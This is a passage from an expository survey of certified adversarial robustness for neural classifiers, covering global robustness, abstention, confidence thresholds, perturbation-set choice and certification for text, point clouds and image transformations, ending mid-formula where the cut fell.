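Le and Cao compare their figures with eleven papers on certified robustness. The largest improvements in those papers were between 2 and 10 points, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals. Le and Cao conclude that such improvements are unconvincing. However, they used ordinary training for their own networks, while the eleven papers propose methods designed to improve certified robustness, and the seed may matter less for those methods. The study gives a good reason to train several networks with different seeds before ranking two methods. It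 does not weaken any individual certificate, because a certificate applies to one trained network.

### The same demand at every input

Even perfect robust accuracy on a test set does not guarantee robustness at unseen inputs. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, note that designers would ideally like to know about all "relevant" inputs, but use a test set because no formal description of those inputs exists. The test set covers very little of the domain. The two closest images in the MNIST test set are 0.33 apart in l-infinity distance, so balls of radius 0.1 around the test images do not touch.

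Global robustness closes this gap by requiring the same thing everywhere. For balls of radius ε, the two properties differ in a single quantifier.

| | Local robustness at x | Global robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | for every x' in X: if ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε, then f(x') = f(x) | for every x and every x' in X: if ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε, then f(x') = f(x) |
| Given in advance | f, ε and x | f and ε |
| What refutes it | one input x' | a pair of inputs |

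In the local formula, x is a fixed input and only x' varies. In the global formula both vary, so it applies to all pairs of nearby inputs.

If the domain is connected, meaning that it is all in one piece, only a constant classifier can satisfy the global formula. To see why, take an input a in one class and an input b in another, and suppose for simplicity that the straight line between them stays in the domain. Divide the line into N equal steps, with N at least ‖b − a‖/ε:

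a₀ = a, a₁, a₂, …, a_N = b.

No step is longer than ε, so global robustness would require f(a₀) = f(a₁) = … = f(a_N), and hence f(a) = f(b). But a and b are in different classes, so at least one step must change the class, and its two endpoints violate the formula. The same argument works in a connected domain that does not contain the whole straight line from a to b, because a chain of short steps still links any two inputs.

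With steps of 8 levels per colour value, for example, it takes at most 32 steps to turn any CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat into any photograph of a truck. A classifier that recognises both must change its answer at some step. The same is true if images can use only the 256 storable levels, because the steps can still link any two images. Reducing ε only increases the number of steps.

The proof guarantees at least one failure, but failures need not be common. With a cut-off of 110 g and ε = 5 g, the sorting machine fails only for letters between about 105 g and 115 g. The proof also requires a chain of permitted alterations from one class to the other. If the domain splits into regions that no such chain connects, a classifier can assign a different class to each region and be globally robust.

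### What the impossibility proof does not rule out

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove the same result and illustrate it with a classifier that has one real-valued input. They trained it on five examples, with 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0, and 0.7 and 1.0 in class 1. The resulting rule chooses class 1 when

0.93198992x − 0.64735516 ≥ 0,

which puts the threshold at about 0.6946 and classifies all five examples correctly. The input 0.7 has almost no robustness, since its distance to the threshold is only about 0.0054. The input 1.0 has a radius of about 0.305. At the threshold itself, the classifier is not robust for any positive radius.

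Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that efforts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile", and that any classifier declared locally robust is guaranteed not to be. The theorem is correct, but these conclusions do not follow from it. The claim that the classifier is robust at 1.0 over a radius of 0.3 concerns only the numbers from 0.7 to 1.3, which are all above the threshold, so the failure at 0.6946 does not contradict it.

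Their conclusion depends on how they formalise an earlier definition of certifiable robustness. Under that definition, a classifier is certifiably robust if, for any input, one can easily obtain a guarantee that the prediction is constant within "some set" around it. They take this to mean that a single ε must work for every input, which the impossibility proof rules out. If the size of the set can depend on the input, the example classifier meets the definition everywhere except at the threshold, because every other input x has a positive radius of |x − 0.6946|.

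Their criticism does apply to broader claims. Tests of verification programs usually sample their inputs from existing datasets, and passing at 100 sampled images shows only that a network is robust at those images. Checking only the five training examples, for instance, would suggest that the one-input classifier is robust at any radius below 0.0054, but at the threshold it is not robust for any positive radius.

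### Declining to answer between classes

A classifier can avoid putting neighbouring inputs in different classes by assigning no class near the boundaries between classes. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an output ⊥ that means "no answer". They call a classifier ε-globally robust if, for every pair of inputs within ε of each other, both receive the same class or at least one receives ⊥.

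Their construction uses a Lipschitz constant K_i for the score of each class i, which limits the change in that score to K_i r when the input moves by a distance r. Let j be the class with the highest score at x. The network computes one extra score, the largest value of

f_i(x) + (K_i + K_j) r

over all other classes i, where f_i(x) is the score of class i. This allows for the worst case, in which a rival's score rises as fast as possible while the score of class j falls as fast as possible. If the extra score is the highest of all, the network outputs ⊥. Whenever it names a class instead, no rival can overtake that class within distance r.

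Setting r = ε/2 makes the classifier ε-globally robust. If two inputs within ε of each other received different classes, their midpoint would lie within ε/2 of both and would have to belong to both classes.

For the sorting machine, let the score for "standard" be 110 − x and the score for "heavy" be x − 110, so both constants are 1. With ε = 5 g, the extra score is 5 more than the lower of these two scores. At 107 g the scores are 3 and −3 and the extra score is 2, so the machine answers "standard". At 108 g the scores are 2 and −2 and the extra score is 3, so the machine gives no answer. It gives no answer between about 107.5 g and 112.5 g, so any two letters it puts in different classes are more than 5 g apart.

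This guarantee is weaker than one that the output stays constant, because a scale error of 5 g can still turn the answer for the 107 g letter into a refusal, which someone then has to deal with. A machine that refuses every letter also satisfies the definition, so Leino and colleagues also report the share of inputs that receive a correct and robust answer. In 2021 this was 63% on MNIST at an l2 radius of 1.58.

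Some classes may not need a gap between them. For example, a satellite image can show both a highway and a pasture, and either label is reasonable. Leino and Fredrikson let the analyst list groups of classes that may border each other directly. Near such a border, the network's answer is guaranteed to stay within the group, but not to be a particular member of it.

### Excusing inputs with low confidence

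Another approach keeps the original classes but imposes the requirement only where the network is confident. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, require that for every pair of inputs x and x',

if ‖x − x'‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ, then f(x') = f(x).

Here conf(x) is the highest softmax output and τ is a threshold. Confidence is usually low near a decision boundary, so a non-constant classifier can satisfy this property. One of their networks used a German dataset of 1,000 records to predict whether people were good or bad credit risks. They proved the property for confidence above 0.75, even at the larger distances they tried, and found counterexamples for thresholds below 0.7.

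Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, call this version asymmetric because only x has to be confident. They argue that it is often too strict. Suppose a network labels a picture "dog" with 95% confidence, and a small change makes it answer "cat" with 60% confidence. An operator who rejects all answers below 80% would never act on the "cat" answer. Their symmetric version therefore requires the same class only when both conf(x) and conf(x') exceed τ. It is equivalent to the definition of Leino and colleagues if every answer with confidence at most τ counts as ⊥.

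The two versions differ for a network with one input x and two class scores, x and 0. The network predicts the first class when x is positive and the second when x is negative. Its confidence reaches 0.75 when the scores differ by ln 3 ≈ 1.10, so it is confident when x > 1.10 or x < −1.10. A confident input can be as little as about 1.10 from a change of class, but it is at least 2.20 from any confident input in the other class. For τ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5, the network therefore satisfies the symmetric version but not the asymmetric one.

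Both versions depend on how the network scales its scores. Halving the scores in this example leaves every prediction unchanged, but the confidence now reaches 0.75 only at x = ±2.20, so the asymmetric property holds at ε = 1.5. If no input reaches the threshold, the property holds but guarantees nothing. A claim of robustness above 75% confidence is therefore informative only when reported with the share of inputs that reach 75%.

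### Limiting the demand to inputs that occur

Most points on the straight line from an image of a cat to an image of a truck are blends that no camera would produce. If the domain contains only inputs that can occur, it may be disconnected, in which case the impossibility proof fails.

The required distance between classes depends on which inputs the analyst restricts. If both x and x' must be inputs that occur, classes more than ε apart are enough. An attacker can create unnatural inputs, though, so it is safer to restrict only x and let x' be any point in the ball. The classes must then be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, as Leino and colleagues prove, two robust inputs in different classes would have a point between them that belonged to both balls. For example, if ε = 5 g and no letter weighs between 95 g and 106 g, a machine can meet the stricter requirement by placing its cut-off at 100.5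 g. Measurements are needed to determine whether real photographs leave such gaps.

Izza and Marques-Silva consider restricting the inputs with explicit rules that exclude impossible ones, or with a probability distribution. They object to the distribution because people must infer it from a tiny fraction of the domain, and because it makes some inputs unlikely without excluding them. They also see no clear way to build a distribution into the programs that prove robustness. These objections rule out an absolute guarantee for every input that might arrive, but they do not affect an estimate of robust accuracy, which applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test set.

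### Checking two inputs at once

Computer scientists call global robustness a two-safety property because refuting it takes two runs of the network. Athavale and colleagues (2024) check it using self-composition, which combines two copies of the network into one that takes both x and x' as input. An existing verification program then searches for a close pair that violates the property.

The computation this approach requires grows quickly. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. An exact program may have to consider the two cases separately for each unit whose input can change sign over the region. For 15 such units there are up to 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations, and for two copies there are up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. A local check covers only a small ball, where many units' inputs keep the same sign, but a global check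 covers the whole domain.

In 2026, Athavale and colleagues reduced the computation needed with a program called TwoSafe, which tracks how far apart the two runs can be at each layer. Suppose a ReLU unit's input is between 0 and 1 in each run and differs by at most 0.001 between them. Computing each run's output range separately and subtracting would give a bound of 1 on the difference between the outputs. Tracking the difference directly gives a bound of 0.001, because a ReLU unit never increases a difference.

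TwoSafe represents each set of possible values as a zonotope, which is a centre plus independent movements along fixed directions. For an input between 0 and 1 with ε = 0.1, both runs share a movement of up to 0.45 either side of 0.5, and each has a separate movement of up to 0.05. Together these cover every permitted pair and no others. The bounds become looser in later layers, and when they are too loose to give an answer, TwoSafe splits the set in two and tries again.

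TwoSafe proved the property for four networks at a radius of 0.001 with a two-hour limit. The last two columns give the lowest confidence threshold at which it succeeded, out of several between 0.6 and 0.99.

| Network's task | Inputs | ReLU units | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Classifying particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
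| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 5 | 300 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Recognising human activity from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The earlier method succeeded only on the smallest of these. On the others, it ran out of time or memory, or reported false counterexamples. Athavale and colleagues put its previous limit at 15 ReLU units, although the 2024 paper describes networks with up to 50 neurons. Programs that check local robustness can handle thousands of neurons.

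The new results are also limited. The radius of 0.001 is tiny for sensor inputs that range from −1 to 1. At a radius of 0.01, TwoSafe proved the symmetric property for the activity network only at thresholds of 0.9 and above, and found a real counterexample at a threshold of 0.6. For the collision-avoidance network, the proof covers only part of the input space, and TwoSafe found no input there that reaches the required confidence, so the guarantee may not apply to any input.

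Some researchers use "global robustness" for a different two-safety property, which limits how much the scores may change. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires an output to differ by at most δ between any two inputs within ε of each other. This suits a cruise-control system, whose output is a number that should not change abruptly. The paper's program, SABRE, splits on the differences between runs, and it solved more of the 817 such problems tested than methods that split on individual units.

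Non-constant classifiers can satisfy this property, but like Lipschitz robustness, it does not by itself keep the class constant. It does provide a quick check for robustness at individual inputs. If every score changes by at most δ within distance ε of x, and the top score at x leads all the others by more than 2δ, then no other class can overtake it, so the classifier is robust at x within that distance.

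## Choosing what the set should contain

The definition of point-wise robustness allows any perturbation set, so the analyst needs some other reason to include an altered input x' in U(x). Two common reasons are that an attacker could turn x into x' and that x' has the same true class as x. Research on images often treats these as one reason, because it began with changes that an attacker can make and a viewer can't see. Other changes can satisfy one but not the other.

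### Where the two grounds disagree

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) used an image editor to turn a handwritten 3 from MNIST into a 5 by changing only 20 of its 784 pixels. If x is the original 3 and U(x) contains every image that differs from it in at most 20 pixels, then U(x) also contains this 5. A classifier that is correct and robust at x must predict 3 for every image in U(x), so it misclassifies the 5.

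An image can also keep its correct label even though the attacker can't produce it. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) lists eyeglasses among the physical objects that have fooled face-recognition systems. The wearer controls the pixels that show the glasses, but not those that show the wall behind. If every wall pixel becomes one level brighter, the picture still shows the same person, but the wearer can't make that change. Keeping the prediction constant under it is correct but doesn't protect against the glasses, though it may help against other disturbances, such as camera noise.

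Some altered inputs have no true class. Tramèr and colleagues allow for this with a "garbage class" for images that people can't label. If someone fades a digit until nobody can read it, keeping the original prediction is neither right nor wrong, and a classifier that can decline to answer should do so.

Definitions of "adversarial example" differ in the same way. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles an existing image. Muthukumar and colleagues count a change only if it preserves the true class of x, so by their definition a classifier that is always right has no adversarial examples.

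### Why norm balls became standard

A norm ball limits only the size of a change. Using one as the perturbation set assumes that an attacker can make small changes and that these changes don't alter the true class. Norm balls are appealing mostly because a norm and a radius specify the set for every image in a dataset, without the analyst needing to know what the images show. This makes it easy to compare many classifiers. For example, Bunzel counted 98 networks that RobustBench ranks on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 8/255.

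Norm balls also make attacks quick to compute. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, changes the image in small steps that increase the network's loss. After each step, it moves the image back to the nearest point of the set, which is called projection. For an l-infinity ball, projection clips each value separately. If a value starts at 100 and the radius is 8 levels, a step to 111 becomes 108. For an l2 ball, projection shrinks the whole change to the permitted length, so a change of (3, −4, 0) becomes (1.5, −2, 0) at a radius of 2.5 levels.

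Adversarial training runs such an attack on every training image. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) used ten steps of 2 levels each, with up to 50 million synthetic images. At that scale, training would be hard with a set that is slow to project onto. An l-infinity ball also makes robustness easier to prove, because it gives each pixel its own interval, and a program can carry these intervals through the network.

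Mangal and colleagues add that nobody has a formal definition of "looks the same" that a prover could use instead. A second neural network could measure the similarity of two images, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, which would make any proof that relied on the second one unsound. According to Muthukumar and colleagues, all such learned similarity measures are vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

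### Two errors that no single radius can fix

The first error is to include points whose true class has changed, like the 5 above. The second is to leave out large changes that are harmless. Moving a white pen stroke on a black background by one pixel switches pixels along its edges between black and white, so the l-infinity distance is 1, the largest possible and about 32 times the usual radius of 8/255. Brightening every colour value in a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat by 20 levels gives an l-infinity distance of 20/255 and an l2 distance of about 4.3, far beyond the usual 0.5, but the photograph still shows a cat. In the rose-hip photograph that Muthukumar and colleagues use, noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation each have an l-infinity size of 240/255 and leave the fruit recognisable.

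Enlarging the ball to include harmless changes soon makes the requirement impossible to meet. When pixel values lie between 0 and 1, an l-infinity ball of radius 1 around any image contains every other image. At radius 0.5, the ball around every image still contains the uniform mid-grey image, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 from the middle of the range. A classifier can give that grey image only one class, so at this radius it can't classify both a 3 and a 5 correctly and robustly.

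Tramèr and colleagues explain why a better distance is hard to find. They call a distance aligned with the true classes if every input is closer to all inputs in its own class than to any input in another class. Difference in weight is not aligned in the letter-sorting example, where letters above 100 g are "heavy". A 98 g letter is 38 g away from a 60 g letter in its own class, but only 3 g away from a 101 g letter in the other. Around the 98 g letter, a radius of 2 g leaves out most standard letters, and a radius of 5 g includes some heavy ones.

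With an aligned distance, one correctly labelled example from each class would be enough to classify any new input correctly, because the nearest example is by definition in the same class as the input. Constructing such a distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier. Choosing a separate radius for each input can keep class-changing points out of the ball, but it can't also include all the harmless ones.

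Photographs have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, at an l2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. They expect this in any collection of images with small objects, since covering one takes only a small l2 change. They also cite earlier work in which l-infinity changes of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, and changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images.

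### Digits that changed class inside a certified ball

To measure the first error, Tramèr and colleagues looked for small changes to MNIST digits that would make people change their answer. For each test digit, their program slightly rotated and shifted the training images from other classes and picked the closest match. It then moved the test digit towards that match as far as the limit on the norm allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, in an editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit agreed on a new class.

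| Images | Share that people put in a new class |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| l0, by program (26 pixels changed on average in successes) | 55% |
| l-infinity 0.3, by program | 21% |
| l-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| l-infinity 0.4, by program | 37% |
| l-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

They then tested a network with a certificate, a proof that it was right and robust at 87% of the MNIST test images for an l-infinity radius of 0.4. On the 100 images that the program had altered within that radius, the network gave the original test label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but where the alteration had changed an image's true class, the constant prediction was wrong.

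A network can achieve this because nearly every MNIST pixel is black or white. A change of 0.4 leaves a black pixel darker than mid-grey and a white pixel lighter than mid-grey, so a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white would give the same output. But a person sees the new grey strokes and reads a different digit. Ordinary test images don't reveal the problem, because the dataset contains only centred, straightened digits in nearly pure black and white.

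Robust networks did worse than an ordinary one on these images. Among the digits that people put in a new class at radius 0.4, an ordinary network matched the human label on 51%. Binary-ABS, a classifier with 60% robust accuracy against attacks at this radius, matched it on 8%. The samples are small, and a radius of 0.4 is nearly 13 times the usual 8/255. However, networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained at radii below 0.1 were also more likely than an ordinary network to miss the change of class. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced this effect but did not remove it.

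### People's accuracy on attacked photographs

RobustBench adopted 8/255 on the understanding that the true class should not change anywhere in the ball. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). The network they had trained, then the most robust at that radius, correctly classified 7,371 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks RobustBench uses. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions of the other 2,629 images and rated their confidence in each answer as high or low. The three people also labelled the originals.

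Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. Assuming they would have classified correctly all 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, which implies about 64% on the 2,629 images that the network got wrong. GPT-4 classified 44% of those correctly.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave its original class, or if one did so with high confidence. This rule made 727 images invalid. In 39% of these, most labellers made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of the wrong class. Most of the rest showed no clear object. Excluding all 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

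So for about 7% of the test images, norm balls of this size contain points that no longer belong to the original class. Requiring the classifier to predict the original class for those images is a mistake. But they account for only 28% of the network's failures. In the other 1,902 failures, at least some of the labellers could still recognise the object.

The study had only three human labellers, all of whom worked on the research, and it used images designed to fool one network. Bartoldson and colleagues note that it doesn't measure how well people would do against attacks designed to fool them. They also fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted from them that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power. This matches the estimate for people, although both figures are rough.

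### The best robust accuracy in 2026

The network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained no longer holds the record. According to Bunzel's survey of July 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench at 8/255 has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and an accuracy of 93.6% on unaltered images. It has the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' network and adds MeanSparse, a technique that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal signals. The closest competitor is a vision transformer, a different kind of network. Wu, Song and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 74.97% for it in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). It is more accurate on unaltered images, at 95.76%.

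Progress has been slow. All 98 networks in Bunzel's survey date from 2024 or earlier, and their average robust accuracy is 53.44%. The record robust accuracy is still about 15 points below the estimate for people.

These figures come from attacks, so they are upper bounds, as Salvatore and colleagues point out. The leaderboard also excludes defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop while classifying, because attacks tailored to such defences often break them, as Huang and colleagues explain. And an average does not show which inputs are easiest to attack, a limitation that Jung and Szyller (2026) stress in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*.

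### Whether attackers make small changes

Gilmer and colleagues object to norm balls on different grounds. They argue that most papers on defences against small changes cite security as the motive but never describe an attacker who has to keep the changes small. They sort attackers by the inputs each is free to submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | A photograph with invisible noise |
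| A given input with any change that preserves its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Any input that looks or sounds genuine | A voice command hidden in a television advertisement |
| Any input that carries a required payload | Malware that still works |
| Any input at all | A voice command when nobody is there to become suspicious |

A small norm ball describes only the first row. In the boxing example, the attacker wants to get past a program that recognises copyrighted video. The viewers want the attacker to succeed and will tolerate obvious changes, so attackers crop the picture or film a television screen. A program could be perfectly robust at 8/255 and still miss all of these streams.

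A more basic difficulty is that the attackers in the last three rows don't start from a given x, so a property defined around x doesn't describe what they do. The record network gets 6.4% of unaltered images wrong, so an attacker who can choose any photograph needs about 16 tries on average to find an error. Robust training can make such errors easier to find, because it tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

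Gilmer and colleagues criticise only defences that claim to improve security. They exempt research that studies small changes for other purposes, and work that limits the attacker for a realistic reason, such as a spam-filter study that restricted how many features the attacker could change. They describe their own scenarios as sketches.

### The case for keeping norm balls

Mangal and colleagues accept that norm balls fit real attackers badly. A norm ball excludes larger changes that real attackers can make, and it gives the attacker too much power by letting them set every pixel independently. Their main reply is that robustness over a small ball is a minimum requirement, because a classifier that fails on changes nobody can see is not ready for uses where security matters.

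This reply works when the attacker can produce every input in the ball, as someone who uploads image files can, because that attacker could then exploit any failure inside it. It doesn't work for a person wearing printed glasses, who can't produce most of the ball. In either case, passing the minimum requirement doesn't show that the classifier would withstand larger changes. Mangal and colleagues cite experiments in which robustness over norm balls also improved robustness to other changes, but these results don't guarantee that it will.

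They also prove a theorem about what certification of a whole test distribution guarantees. If a network is right and certifiably robust at 87% of inputs, it will be right on at least 87% of them after any attack within the ball. The proof has two steps:

- Since the attack doesn't change the true class, being right at x + δ means giving the true class of x.
- The network gives that class for every δ in the ball at each input where it is right and certified.

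The first step assumes, as Mangal and colleagues state, that the true class is constant over the ball around every input that can occur, and that inputs in different classes are at least 2ε apart. They call this mild and cite evidence that real datasets are well separated. But separation between existing images doesn't show that the true class is constant between them, since the altered digits in the MNIST study were not in the dataset. In that study, the assumption failed so badly that a network with 87% certified accuracy was right on only 12% of the images altered by hand. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the assumption appears to fail for a much smaller share of images.

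Both positions can be correct. Gilmer and colleagues establish that a norm-ball result is not evidence of security until someone describes an attacker whom the ball fits, but they don't show that such results are false or useless. Mangal and colleagues establish that a certificate needs a precisely defined set and rules out every attack within the ball, including attacks nobody has invented yet, which leaves open whether attackers will stay inside it.

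### Questions to answer before fixing a set

An analyst can avoid most of these problems by describing the source of the changes before choosing a norm or a radius. The table lists the questions to ask and their answers for two of the examples above, a letter scale that can be off by up to 5 g and a program that looks for illegal streams.

| Question | Letter scale | Stream detector |
|---|---|---|
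| Who or what alters the input? | An inaccurate scale | A person who wants to avoid detection |
| What does the alteration start from? | The letter's real weight | The original broadcast |
| What changes are possible? | Any error of up to 5 g | Cropping, borders, filming a screen and other edits |
| What must stay the same? | Nothing, since the scale has no goal | The match must be watchable |
| What is the right answer for the altered input? | The class of the real weight | "Copyrighted" |
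| How can the analyst check that answer? | Weigh some letters on an accurate scale | Show altered clips to viewers |
| Can a program search or prove over the set? | Yes, it is a single interval | Only after someone expresses the edits in numbers |

The answer to the fifth question determines whether the classifier should be required to give the same prediction across the whole set. That requirement makes sense for an inaccurate scale, which changes only the measured weight of a letter, but not for a sender who adds paper, which changes the actual weight. To check the answer for photographs, people need to look at the most damaging points in the set as well as random ones, because random noise rarely changes what a picture shows.

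Gilmer and colleagues also ask what the attacker knows about the classifier and whether the attacker or the defender moves first. These questions matter when the evidence of robustness comes from attacks, since an attacker who knows more may find failures that a test missed. They don't affect the choice of U(x), because a classifier that is robust over the whole set gives the same answer at every point in it, even if the attacker knows everything about the network.

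## Sets defined by permitted edits: text, point clouds, tables and image transformations

A norm ball permits the same displacements around every input. For text, three-dimensional scans and database records, the permitted changes depend on the input. The sentence determines which words can replace one another, and an edit can delete only points that the scan contains. An analyst therefore writes an editing rule, and U(x) contains everything the rule can produce from x. Photographs can have such sets too, for example all rotated copies of one picture.

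### A list of substitutes for each word

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained networks to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A network with ordinary training correctly labelled a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

For each position i in a review x, Jia and colleagues define a list S(x, i) of the words allowed there, including the original word. U(x) contains every text that takes one word from each list. Here is an invented example, "This funny film has a great cast":

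| Word | Substitutes | Options, including the original |
|---|---|---|
| funny | amusing, comic, hilarious | 4 |
| film | movie, picture | 3 |
| great | superb, wonderful, terrific, fantastic, brilliant | 6 |
| cast | ensemble | 2 |

The other three words have no substitutes, so U(x) contains 4 × 3 × 6 × 2 = 144 sentences. If none of the words had substitutes, U(x) would contain only the original sentence.

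A program can check 144 sentences one by one, but a long review has too many variants to check this way. If each word has three substitutes, 52 words give more than 10³¹ variants. The median review in IMDB, the collection that Jia and colleagues used, has about that many variants, and the review with the most has 10²⁷¹.

The network converts each word into a list of numbers, called a word vector. To cover all the variants at once, they draw the smallest box around the vectors of all the words in S(x, i) for each i, then compute what the network can output for any points in these boxes. A successful proof covers every combination of substitutions, but a proof may fail even when the classifier is robust to all of them, because the boxes also contain points that match no word.

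The best network was provably right on every variant for 74.2% of 1,000 random test reviews. An attack that searched for harmful substitutions reduced its accuracy to 75.0%, so its robust accuracy on these reviews is between 74.2% and 75.0%. A network of the same design with ordinary training had 7.9% accuracy under attack and was provably right on every variant for 0.1% of reviews. Adding four random variants of each review to the training data raised accuracy under attack to only 35.2%. Robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

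### What happens when the lists are wrong

Jia and colleagues started each word's list of allowed substitutes with up to eight of its nearest neighbours, using word vectors that place antonyms far apart. At test time, they used a language model to remove substitutes that made the review much less plausible. The same word can therefore have different substitutes in different sentences.

Jia and colleagues also computed every list of allowed substitutes from the original text. An earlier attack had changed one word at a time and looked up new neighbours after each change, which let the meaning drift. To see how far such chains of substitutions can reach, they grouped each word with its neighbours, their neighbours and so on. Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 19,122 were in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". If U(x) allowed all substitutions within this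 group, a robust classifier would have to give "a good film" and "a bad film" the same label.

The opposite problem is that a guarantee can be empty. Nearly half the vocabulary, 24,389 words, had no neighbours. A review made up only of such words has no variants, so a certificate for it guarantees nothing beyond the prediction on the original review. Certified accuracy on text is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the typical size of the sets.

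Even good lists leave out typos, inserted or deleted words, paraphrases that restructure a sentence, and synonyms the analyst didn't think of. An attacker doesn't have to keep to the analyst's lists.

### Text classifiers and language models since 2019

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports a certified accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB, slightly above the 2019 result. It also reports that the box method gave no usable result for BERT, a much deeper language model, because the bounds widen at every layer.

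Recent work uses the same kind of set. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, define U(x) as a product of synonym lists and train networks whose outputs change slowly with the word vectors. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also limit how quickly that rate of change varies. They prove a bound on how much the output can change and report a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for sorting Yahoo! Answers questions into ten topics.

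This figure is the network's accuracy under one attack, measured rather than proved, on 1,000 questions that it had already classified correctly. The network gets only 63.3% of unaltered questions right, so it classifies about 57% of all questions correctly both before and after the attack. The attack also took its substitutes from a different source than the lists that define U(x), so the result is only indirect evidence about that set.

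For large language models, one option is randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over the model's outputs on many noisy copies of an input. *CluCERT* (2025) creates the copies by masking random words and replacing them with similar ones. Its guarantee applies to the vote, so it doesn't cover a single query to the model.

Voting requires many runs of the model for each prompt. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, avoid this by correcting the average shift that small prompt changes cause in a model's outputs. They tested the method on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using changes such as typos and different prompt formats. Their certificates hold with a stated probability when the changes are random, so they don't cover an attacker who picks the most damaging change.

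### Points added, deleted or moved

A laser scanner can record an object as a point cloud, an unordered set of points with three coordinates each. Two clouds can have different numbers of points, so a norm can't directly measure the distance between them. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, count edited points instead:

d(P, P') = max(|P|, |P'|) − |P ∩ P'|.

Here |P| is the number of points in cloud P, and P ∩ P' contains the points that both clouds share. If an attacker deletes 20 points from a cloud of 10,000 and adds 30, the new cloud has 10,010 points and shares 9,980 with the original, so the distance is 30. Twenty of the additions count as replacements for the deleted points. U(P) contains every cloud within distance t of P.

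PointCert uses each point's coordinates to assign it to one of 400 groups. A network classifies each group separately, and PointCert predicts the class with the most votes. Adding or deleting a point affects one group, while moving a point can affect two.

Suppose 301 groups vote for "chair" and 60 for "table", the runner-up. Each affected group can switch its vote from "chair" to "table", so "chair" still wins by 181 to 180 after 120 additions. The certificate therefore covers up to 120 added points or 60 moved ones.

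On ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional objects with 10,000 points each, PointCert had a certified accuracy of 79% against edits to as many as 50 points, while two earlier methods had 0%. Unlike PointCert's guarantees, theirs also have a small probability of being wrong.

The 50 edited points may move any distance, but the other 9,950 must stay exactly where they are. Turning the object slightly moves nearly every point, so the number of edited points is close to 10,000 and the certificate doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply to sensor noise that shifts every point by a fraction of a millimetre. Zhang and colleagues cite other methods for certifying robustness to rotations.

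The limit t also has to suit the size of the cloud. If a scanner records a distant car as only 50 points, a limit of 50 allows the attacker to replace all of them. U(P) then contains every cloud of 50 points, including scans of pedestrians, so a classifier that can tell cars from pedestrians can't be robust over this set.

### Rotated, blurred and brightened images

Rotating a photograph changes many pixels, but a single number, the angle, determines all the changes. Li, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, write φ(x, α) for the image that results from transforming x with parameter α. The perturbation set is

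U(x) = {φ(x, α) : α in S},

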